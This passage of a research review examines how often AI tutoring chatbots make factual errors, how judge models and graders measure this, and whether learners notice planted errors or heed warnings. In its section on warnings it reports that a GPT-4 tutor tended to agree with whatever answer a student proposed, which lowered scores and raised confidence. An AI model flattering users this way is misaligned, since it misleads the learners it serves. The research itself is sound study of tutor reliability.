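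Internal inconsistency covers only contradictions among the chatbot's own statements. In one of the study's examples, a chatbot says that mitosis produces two identical cells and later says that it produces four. None of the 29 kinds specifically covers misreporting the student, so a false "You answered 48" would presumably count as incorrect content. The study therefore can't show how errors in real use divide between local and global.

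These rates are also per conversation, whereas most graded tests report errors per reply. The 900 conversations contained 10,461 messages. If about half came from the chatbots, at least 1.7% of their replies contained an error that the judge recognised, and more did if some conversations had several such replies.

Five chatbots supplied 56.4% of the conversations, so the results depend heavily on a few teachers' designs. When the data was exported, most of the chatbots ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The conversations go back to early 2025, so the older conversations must have involved earlier models.

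### Errors the judge could not verify

Of the 35 chatbots, 32 had at least one attached file. Liu and colleagues based their coding on the conversation and the teacher's instructions, and they do not say that the judge received the contents of the files. The judge could use its own knowledge to check a derivative and the transcript to find a self-contradiction, but it probably couldn't check what a chatbot said about a syllabus.

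A judge without the syllabus would miss a wrong due date or an invented late-work penalty. This risk is common because four of the ten most used chatbots mainly answer questions about course rules and logistics. The judge could also mark a true statement about the course as fabricated because it had no evidence to support it. Missed errors seem more likely than false alarms, so 10.1% is probably an underestimate.

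Grounding failures are the hardest errors for the judge to detect without the source documents. If the instructions mention an attached rubric, the judge can detect that the chatbot graded an essay by generic criteria instead, but it needs the rubric itself to detect that the chatbot misstated it. The low rate of grounding failures is therefore weak evidence that these chatbots used their documents well.

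Two of the researchers coded 45 conversations by hand to calibrate the judge. Their agreement with each other was 0.71, where 1 is perfect. After they settled their differences, the judge's agreement with the settled labels was 0.85. That is a good result for the 29 kinds of failure taken together, but it is weak evidence of how well the judge finds false statements, because if 10% of conversations contain incorrect content, only four or five of the 45 would have included any.

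### A trial of added instructions

Liu and colleagues then tried to reduce the six most common failures without changing the teachers' instructions. Their system, which they call a harness, adds three things:

- Before the conversation, the model lists what the teacher expects the student to do, with a supporting quotation for each item.
- The chatbot opens by explaining its role.
- With every reply, the model receives six extra instructions, one for each kind of failure.

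The instruction about incorrect content tells the model to distinguish what it can see in the conversation from general knowledge, and both from details in sources it can't verify. When the model lacks enough evidence, it should admit uncertainty and help with the part it can support.

The researchers recruited 200 American college students online and randomly assigned each to one of the ten most used chatbots, with or without the harness. Each student read a card describing the chatbot's intended user, played that role for at least three minutes, and received $3 plus a possible bonus. The same judge model coded the conversations.

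| Failure | Without harness | With harness |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped workflow step | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| Cognitive overload | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Several questions at once | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Forbidden action | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Incorrect content | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| No introduction | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Full solution given too early (not a target) | 6.0% | 9.8% |

Incorrect content fell by 8.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 14.1). With 100 students in each group, that is roughly ten conversations versus two, so the fall is probably real but its size is uncertain.

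The cause is also unclear, because the researchers did not test the parts of the harness separately. The instruction to stay within the evidence is an obvious candidate, but the harness also included an instruction to keep answers to broad questions short, and shorter answers contain fewer claims that could be wrong.

No external fact-checker helped write or grade the replies. When a chatbot says it can't confirm a due date, it removes a claim the judge might have marked as fabricated, but the student still doesn't know the date. Participants had to open the course material before they began, so some could have spotted a wrong date, but the published results come only from the judge.

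The two descriptions of the control group are hard to reconcile. According to an appendix, the chatbots in both groups received the names of the attached files but not their contents. The main text describes the control chatbots as duplicates of the originals, which presumably could read their files. If the appendix is right, the trial tested syllabus chatbots that could not read the syllabus. If the control chatbots could read their files, the two groups differed in file access as well as in the harness.

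### A voice tutor in a classroom

Human graders who can see the student's work avoid some of these problems. For *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) recorded 23 German children aged 9 to 13 in December 2025 as they learned Scratch, a programming language that uses coloured blocks. Each child spent about 45 minutes talking to a voice version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that had access to the child's screen. The researchers graded 1,170 of the tutor's replies against the recordings.

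They had first run a pilot in which an adult described prepared mistakes to the tutor in a quiet room.

| | Pilot with an adult | Classroom |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a central factual error | 15.3% | 17.0% |
| Replies with an incorrect instruction | 7.3% | 19.7% |
| Replies that fit what the user had just said or done | 100% | 80.3% |
| Missed an existing mistake, among replies where one was at issue | 15.7% | 61.5% |

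Central factual errors, such as naming the wrong colour for a group of blocks, were about as common in the classroom as in the pilot, but the tutor tracked the child's situation much less accurately. The children typically spoke about six words at a time, and they interrupted the tutor 220 times. The classroom model was also slightly newer than the pilot's, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that tests with cooperative adults underestimate local errors more than global ones.

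In one exchange, the tutor asked about the position of some blocks, the child answered "yes", and the tutor wrongly confirmed that the blocks were correctly nested. A checker that had only the transcript would have missed the error, because the tutor agreed with the child and the evidence was on the screen.

Many replies could concern the same unresolved mistake, so the 61.5% doesn't mean that the tutor never found most of the mistakes. Jacobs and colleagues also acknowledge that their main grader taught these classes, and they give no measure of agreement between graders. The rate of factual error is less surprising for a voice tutor of that period. In an earlier study that Jacobs and colleagues cite, 119 of 416 pieces of spoken feedback (28.6%) from a 2024 OpenAI model were incorrect.

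### Five errors in 3,617 messages

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi, reports five factual errors in 3,617 drafted replies, or 0.1%. In a trial in five British secondary schools, LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash tuned for teaching, drafted replies to students who had got a mathematics question wrong. Seventeen qualified teachers, working as tutors, reviewed every draft and could edit or replace it before the student saw it.

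The model's task was much easier than the voice tutor's because for each session it received the question, the student's wrong answer and a prepared explanation of the misconception behind it. This is consistent with controlled tests showing that small models make fewer errors when they are told whether the student is right.

The count may also miss some errors. The tutors found the five errors after the trial, when they systematically reviewed the 926 drafts they had edited or rewritten, so 0.5% of the reviewed drafts contained a recorded error. The other 2,691 drafts had been sent unchanged. A tutor had approved each one, often while handling several students at once, and any error the tutor overlooked would not be in the count.

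### Counting errors in Khanmigo

Khan Academy has much more data than any of these studies. The product tests used to make Khanmigo faster were part of a series covering more than 15 million conversations. Khan Academy reports that mathematical accuracy held steady, but does not give the accuracy rate.

*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisation measures the tutor's mathematical errors. A judge model checks for three kinds of error: the tutor states invalid mathematics, rejects a student's valid mathematics, or accepts a student's invalid mathematics. The metric is the share of conversations containing mathematics in which the judge finds such an error. Compared with human graders, the judge misses 41% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of accurate messages.

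Udeshi and colleagues correct their results for these faults. In its simplest form, if the judge flags a share q of replies, has recall r and wrongly flags a share f of good replies, then the true share of wrong replies is

b = (q − f) / (r − f)

The table applies this to an invented case in which the judge flags 6.1% of replies and has a recall of 59%.

| Share of good replies wrongly flagged | Estimated share of wrong replies |
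|---|---|
| 4% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 2.0% |
| 6% | 0.2% |

If the rate of false flags is uncertain by one percentage point, the estimate can range from almost no errors to errors in nearly one reply in 26. A judge like this therefore can't establish how often the tutor is wrong when errors are rare.

The judge is better at comparing two versions of a tutor. If it is equally reliable on both, the formula implies that the difference in flag rates will be 54% of the true difference, and with hundreds of thousands of conversations even a small difference will be measurable. The claim that accuracy held steady is therefore believable, provided the new version did not make kinds of errors that the judge is worse at detecting.

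The number of errors that reach a student also depends on how much the student uses the tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Students messaged Khanmigo in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

### What teachers and students notice

For *Don't Forget the Teachers*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2025) interviewed 23 educators and employees of six education technology companies between November 2023 and February 2024. Ten of the educators had personally noticed a hallucination, and fewer had directly experienced any other kind of harm the interviews covered.

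The interviewed educators varied in how concerned they were about hallucinations, and having seen one did not clearly raise their concern. Based on the researchers' list of interviewees, 6 of the 10 who had noticed a hallucination were more concerned, compared with 5 of the 13 who had not. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance. The sample also leaned towards educators who already used language models and liked them.

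Many of the educators felt able to handle hallucinations. They used the models to prepare material that they could review before students saw it, or taught students to check a chatbot's answers. They worried most about students using a chatbot alone. One said that a child who encounters a misconception at home may believe it because "the computer said it", which undoes work done in class.

Four of the six companies limited the risk of errors by using language models to generate fixed content that people reviewed before students saw it. This works for a worksheet, but a live tutor writes its replies while the student waits, so no one can review them first. Two companies gave teachers access to their students' chat logs, but a teacher can find an error there only after the student has read it.

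In KQED's *Researchers Combat AI Hallucinations in Math*, the journalist Jill Barshay describes testing the tutoring chatbot Khanmigo on a basic algebra problem with negative exponents. Khanmigo rejected her correct answer and accepted it only after she had typed it three times. The test took place several months before the article, which dates from May 2024 or later, so it came before many of Khanmigo's improvements. One case also can't show how common such errors were.

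Two cases show that users need to know the material already to find a chatbot's error. Barshay kept typing the same answer because she knew it was right. A less certain student would probably have changed it, and the transcript would then have looked like a successful correction. The student who objected when Jill Watson expanded "RPM" incorrectly also knew better.

Student complaints can reveal only some of a chatbot's errors. *WIP* (2025), a work-in-progress paper on a GPT-4o tutor for a university course in circuit analysis, reports 66 responses to a question about whether the homework feedback was useful. One response reported errors in the feedback. In another, categorized as "Other", a student said that the tutor had rejected an answer identical to the one it gave as correct. Students can spot that kind of contradiction without knowing any circuit theory, but they could mistake an error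 in the tutor's own solution for new knowledge.

Students can also dispute correct answers. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) gave recruited students a button for disputing an AI tutor's answers to practice questions for a graduate admissions test. Students disputed about 11% of the quantitative answers from GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate of any model. Nobody checked whether each dispute was justified. The disputes still seem somewhat informative, because models whose practice problems expert tutors preferred tended to receive fewer of them.

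Warnings don't reliably make students more alert. Before their lesson, the 23 children in the Scratch study watched a video explaining that the tutor could make mistakes. Afterwards, nine still said they trusted its answers to always be correct, and only seven said they had noticed it making mistakes or talking nonsense. Adults also have trouble noticing errors. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes a university course that replaced lectures with weekly tests, where seven of 18 students said they could tell only sometimes or rarely when an AI explanation was wrong. The other 11 may have been too optimistic, since students who miss an error usually get no sign that they missed it.

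To find such errors, someone who knows the subject and has the course documents needs to read replies that nobody has complained about. The sample does not have to be huge, because if an expert checks 300 randomly chosen replies and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%.

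## Experiments on what wrong answers do to learners

When a tutor's checks miss an error, only the student can still catch it. Researchers have tested how often students catch such errors and how much the ones they miss hurt their learning, mostly by planting false statements in feedback or chatbot replies.

### Feedback that was always wrong

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, gave 252 learners twelve mathematics problems covering three learning objectives and randomly assigned each learner to one of four groups. Three groups received feedback written by a language model. The feedback never contained errors in one group, contained them half the time in another, and always contained them in the third. The fourth group received no feedback. For each lesson, learners answered the same two questions before and after, and the learning gain is the difference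 between their average scores.

Learners improved significantly whether their feedback was always accurate or always contained errors, and both groups gained significantly more than the group without feedback. The group whose feedback always contained errors also spent more time on the task than the group without feedback and reported more confusion. Learners judged the feedback less accurate when it contained more errors, and those who already knew more mathematics were better at judging its accuracy.

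Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners in the always-wrong group noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and therefore thought harder about the mathematics. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, cite a similar finding, that students understood a topic better after correcting faulty worked solutions than after studying only correct ones. But students in such exercises normally know that the solution is faulty, whereas chatbot users have to discover the errors themselves.

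The group without feedback saw the same questions twice and gained less, so the learners who got feedback didn't improve just by remembering the test questions. However, the experiment can't establish that the extra time caused the learning. The researchers assigned the feedback but not the time, and learners may have taken longer because they were confused.

Two of the results fit the explanation poorly:

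- The group whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly. If accurate feedback teaches and noticing errors also teaches, a mixture should teach too.
- Prior knowledge affected how well learners judged accuracy, but it did not significantly change the effect of the feedback on learning. If noticing errors produced the gains, the learners who were better at noticing should have gained more.

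Mixed feedback may have come out worst by chance, which is at least as likely as the explanation that learners couldn't tell which half to trust. Each group had about 63 learners. If the three objectives were three lessons, the test had only six questions, and each right answer was worth 17 percentage points.

Feedback that contains an error can still be mostly right. Suppose feedback on the tank problem correctly tells the student to collect the x terms and reaches 3/8x = 12, but then gives x = 36 instead of 32. It would count as wrong, yet a student could learn the method from it. A study that separated such slips from false rules would be more informative, and Steinbach and colleagues recommend that later research distinguish types of error.

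Steinbach and colleagues' summary of the study gives two incompatible results for how useful learners found the feedback. One is that the group whose feedback was always wrong rated it more useful than the other two feedback groups did. The other is that learners found the feedback less useful as errors increased. Steinbach and colleagues use the second result to argue that learners' impressions are a poor guide to what they learn, but that argument fails if the first result is right.

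### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, found much more harm. They built an introductory statistics chatbot and placed it in an online course with practice problems. For some learners, the researchers programmed it to make a specific factual error about the topic. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, could use the chatbot as much or as little as they liked.

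Learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, even though the conditions were favourable for catching errors. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from Li's university, participants had an online textbook and a search engine. Every chatbot response had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

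Learners who encountered chatbot errors averaged 25% to 30% on the practice problems, while those who encountered none averaged 60% to 66% on the same problems. Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but if most had, their scores would presumably not have fallen by half. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered learners' confidence in their own ability.

In interviews and surveys, learners explained why they hadn't checked the chatbot's replies. Some checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't work for beginners who know little about the subject or misunderstand it. Others assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. Learners who trusted it less reported its errors more often.

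Participants who had used chatbots less, or whose first language was not English, were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered scores most among women and among learners who knew less statistics beforehand. The groups that reported fewer errors were not simply those whose scores fell most, so failing to notice errors probably does not fully explain the lower scores. All these group differences are uncertain because the study had only 177 participants.

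The study was quasi-experimental, so without full random assignment the researchers had to adjust statistically for differences between learners. A gap of 30 points or more is hard to attribute entirely to such differences. A better reason for caution is that learners solved the scored practice problems with the chatbot at hand. Their scores partly measure whether they used a false answer, which is not quite the same as what they would remember a month later.

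A gap this large doesn't mean that a real chatbot would halve anyone's marks. If an error costs about 35 points on the problem it concerns, and a share b of answers are wrong, the average loss is

35 × b

or 0.7 points when one answer in fifty is wrong, a plausible rate for a deployed tutor. This assumes that each error affects one problem. A false rule about, say, when to reject a hypothesis would affect many more, and the loss would fall mainly on beginners.

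Removing a chatbot's errors would not be enough to make it educational. In autumn 2025, researchers at the University of Maryland randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add an assistant grounded in course material to their classes. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the assistant reduced students' engagement and lowered their grades.

### Why the two results differ

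| | Steinbach and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mathematics | Introductory statistics |
| Where the errors appeared | Feedback on set problems | Replies in an open-ended chat |
| Main comparison | Feedback with errors against no feedback | A chatbot with errors against one without |
| Sign of noticing | A lower rating for accuracy | A successful report |
| Measure of learning | Gain from pre-test to post-test | Accuracy on practice problems |

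The two main comparisons are compatible, because faulty feedback can be better than none even if a faulty chatbot is much worse than an accurate one. The studies conflict only over whether faulty help is worse than accurate help. In their summary, Steinbach and colleagues do not mention a difference in learning between the always-wrong and always-accurate groups, but failing to find a difference with groups of 63 is weak evidence that there isn't one.

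The form of the help probably matters too. A learner who receives feedback on a problem has usually tried it and can compare the feedback with their own answer, while someone who asks a chatbot what a p-value is may have nothing to compare the reply with. The errors in Li's study also concerned the topic of the practice problems, so believing them led more or less directly to wrong answers.

Learners were also more likely to become suspicious when every piece of feedback contained an error. They have less reason to check a tutor that is usually right. The lowest nonzero error rate that Steinbach and colleagues tested was 50%, which no school would tolerate. Li's result seems the better guide to ordinary chatbot use by beginners, although neither experiment shows what happens when errors are rare.

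### Noticing errors with and without being asked

Students do much better when told to look for errors. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four physics solutions by GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong, and asked whether each was correct. The students accepted a wrong solution in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1%).

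These students caught errors that comparing several sampled answers would probably miss. Deutsch and Oca ran GPT-5.1 a hundred times on each question, and for both questions it got wrong in the survey, it chose the same wrong answer in most runs. The students could draw on their coursework, since everyone in the survey had taken or was taking mechanics or electromagnetism.

They also rejected many correct solutions, which would matter more in real use. If only 5% of a tutor's replies were wrong and students judged them with the same accuracy, about 19% of their rejections would be justified, according to the formula for a checker's precision.

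Deutsch and Oca found that students who used AI more often had lower scores, and concluded that these students were worse at detecting hallucinations. However, the score counts all four of a student's judgements, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. Frequent AI users may have scored lower because they rejected more correct solutions, and the survey included too few wrong solutions (two per student) to rule this out.

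Students rarely mention errors when nobody asks about them. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) describes a trial of GPT-4o feedback with 38 entrants to the German Physics Olympiad, who are presumably better than most students at spotting physics errors. Two people checked the 64 cases of feedback that students had rated and found errors in 13. Only two students mentioned errors in their written comments.

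On the problem that most students attempted, students rated the correctness of faulty feedback 4.0 out of 5 on average, and that of correct feedback 4.3. Only nine students were in the faulty-feedback group, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. One student gave the lowest possible rating because the system had rejected a correct solution that used unconventional axes.

In *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024), two machine learning experts judged 97.6% of a lecture-video tutor's answers correct. Here too, no learner pointed out any of the remaining errors in a message. Most of the material was new to the learners, so they probably didn't notice the errors.

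### Whether web search helps

Li's participants missed most errors even though they could search the web. Search results did help the 560 American adults in *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), but these participants were not being tutored. They rated the accuracy of answers to general questions, on topics such as health and law, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

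Each person saw nine questions with answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1. Three answers were true, three contained a minor hallucination and three a major one. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results.

| | True answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
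| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participant searched | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated true answers only 0.32 points higher than answers with minor hallucinations. The gap grew to 0.62 when people were given results and to 0.74 when they had to search for themselves. Of the two, only searching increased people's trust in true answers. Even after searching, people rated answers with minor hallucinations above the middle of the scale, although about nine in ten search results included a correct answer.

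Nahar and colleagues' experiment differed from Li's mainly in giving participants the evidence or requiring them to find it. A learner in the middle of a problem has to decide that a reply is worth checking, and most of Li's learners evidently did not, or checked badly. A tutor could remove that step by supplying sources with its factual claims. This would have a small drawback for the developer, because participants who saw search results rated the language model lower (about 3.3 out of 5, compared with 3.55).

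### Contradictions compared with false facts

No experiment seems to have compared how often learners catch contradictions within a conversation with how often they catch false statements about the outside world. Li planted factual errors, and Steinbach and colleagues do not separate the two kinds in their results. Beyond these studies, there are only scattered cases.

One example comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the British trial in which people reviewed every draft. The model drafted a question asking a student to explain why the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2, and the human tutor changed the 2 to a 3. The trial's records list this as a mathematical error, but the draft was restating the student's answer, so the model had apparently misquoted the student. A child who had just typed 3 would have a good chance of noticing the mistake.

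Learners find it harder to use a contradiction between two of the tutor's own statements. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computing students, an AI tutor accepted a student's answer that some code removed the non-string items from a list, when it removed the strings. The student noticed the error only after the tutor supplied model answers, and blamed the AI's poor memory. Participants in the study usually played down the mistakes they noticed, especially when the tutor admitted and corrected them.

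*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) quotes another student, in a university databases course, who complained about both kinds of error. The tutor had said one thing and then corrected itself, leaving the student "not sure what to believe", and it had also confidently contradicted the lecture slides. The student could check the tutor's claims against the slides in the second case, but the self-correction did not show which version was right.

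Learners are probably good at noticing when a tutor misquotes them, fairly good at noticing when it reverses itself, and poor at noticing false facts about a new subject. Researchers could test this by planting one error of each kind in otherwise identical lessons, at a realistic rate, and recording which errors learners report and how they score on a later test.

### Warnings

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. In spring 2024, Bo and colleagues tested a stronger version with 199 students in the databases course. Students answered a difficult question alone, then could revise their answer with help from a GPT-4 tutor. For about half of them, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check its accuracy.

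The tutor was often misleading on this question. It tended to agree with whatever option a student proposed, which was unhelpful when "none of these" was a choice. After students consulted it, their scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1, but their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale.

After students consulted the tutor, their scores fell by 0.05 with the reminders and by 0.14 without them. The difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.06). This is encouraging, particularly as the reminders take almost no effort to add, but even if the effect is real, they didn't fully prevent the drop. Bo and colleagues also expect the effect to wear off as students get used to the message.

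Nagashima and colleagues tested a single pop-up, shown three times, on 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo. A cartoon fox called Maddox gave the students hints on simultaneous equations. Some students read in the pop-up that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance, while the others read only that they should pay careful attention to its messages. The hints were written in advance and contained no errors.

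Students who saw the warning asked for more hints, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75. Their error rate and the time they spent did not change significantly. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that these students may have been thinking more carefully about the guidance, but asking Maddox for more hints is a poor way to check whether its guidance is right. The students may just have felt less sure of themselves. The warning changed their behaviour, but the experiment could not show whether it helps students detect mistakes, because there were none to find. Cancelled classes also left too few post-tests to measure learning.

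*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to the statistics experiment, changed the chatbot's style instead. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but learners did not consult other sources more often. This is the closest thing to evidence that the kind of error matters, because a reader can find a fallacy in the reply itself without looking anything up.

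A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Some learners stopped relying on the chatbot but did not make the effort to consult another source. Expressing doubt about every reply also does not show which ones are wrong, so learners who take the doubt seriously have to question the right answers too.

Warnings that appear only on doubtful replies, like Jill Watson's low-confidence notices, avoid this problem in principle. Their value depends on how often the checker that triggers them is right, and on whether students who see them open the textbook. None of these experiments tested selective warnings on learners.
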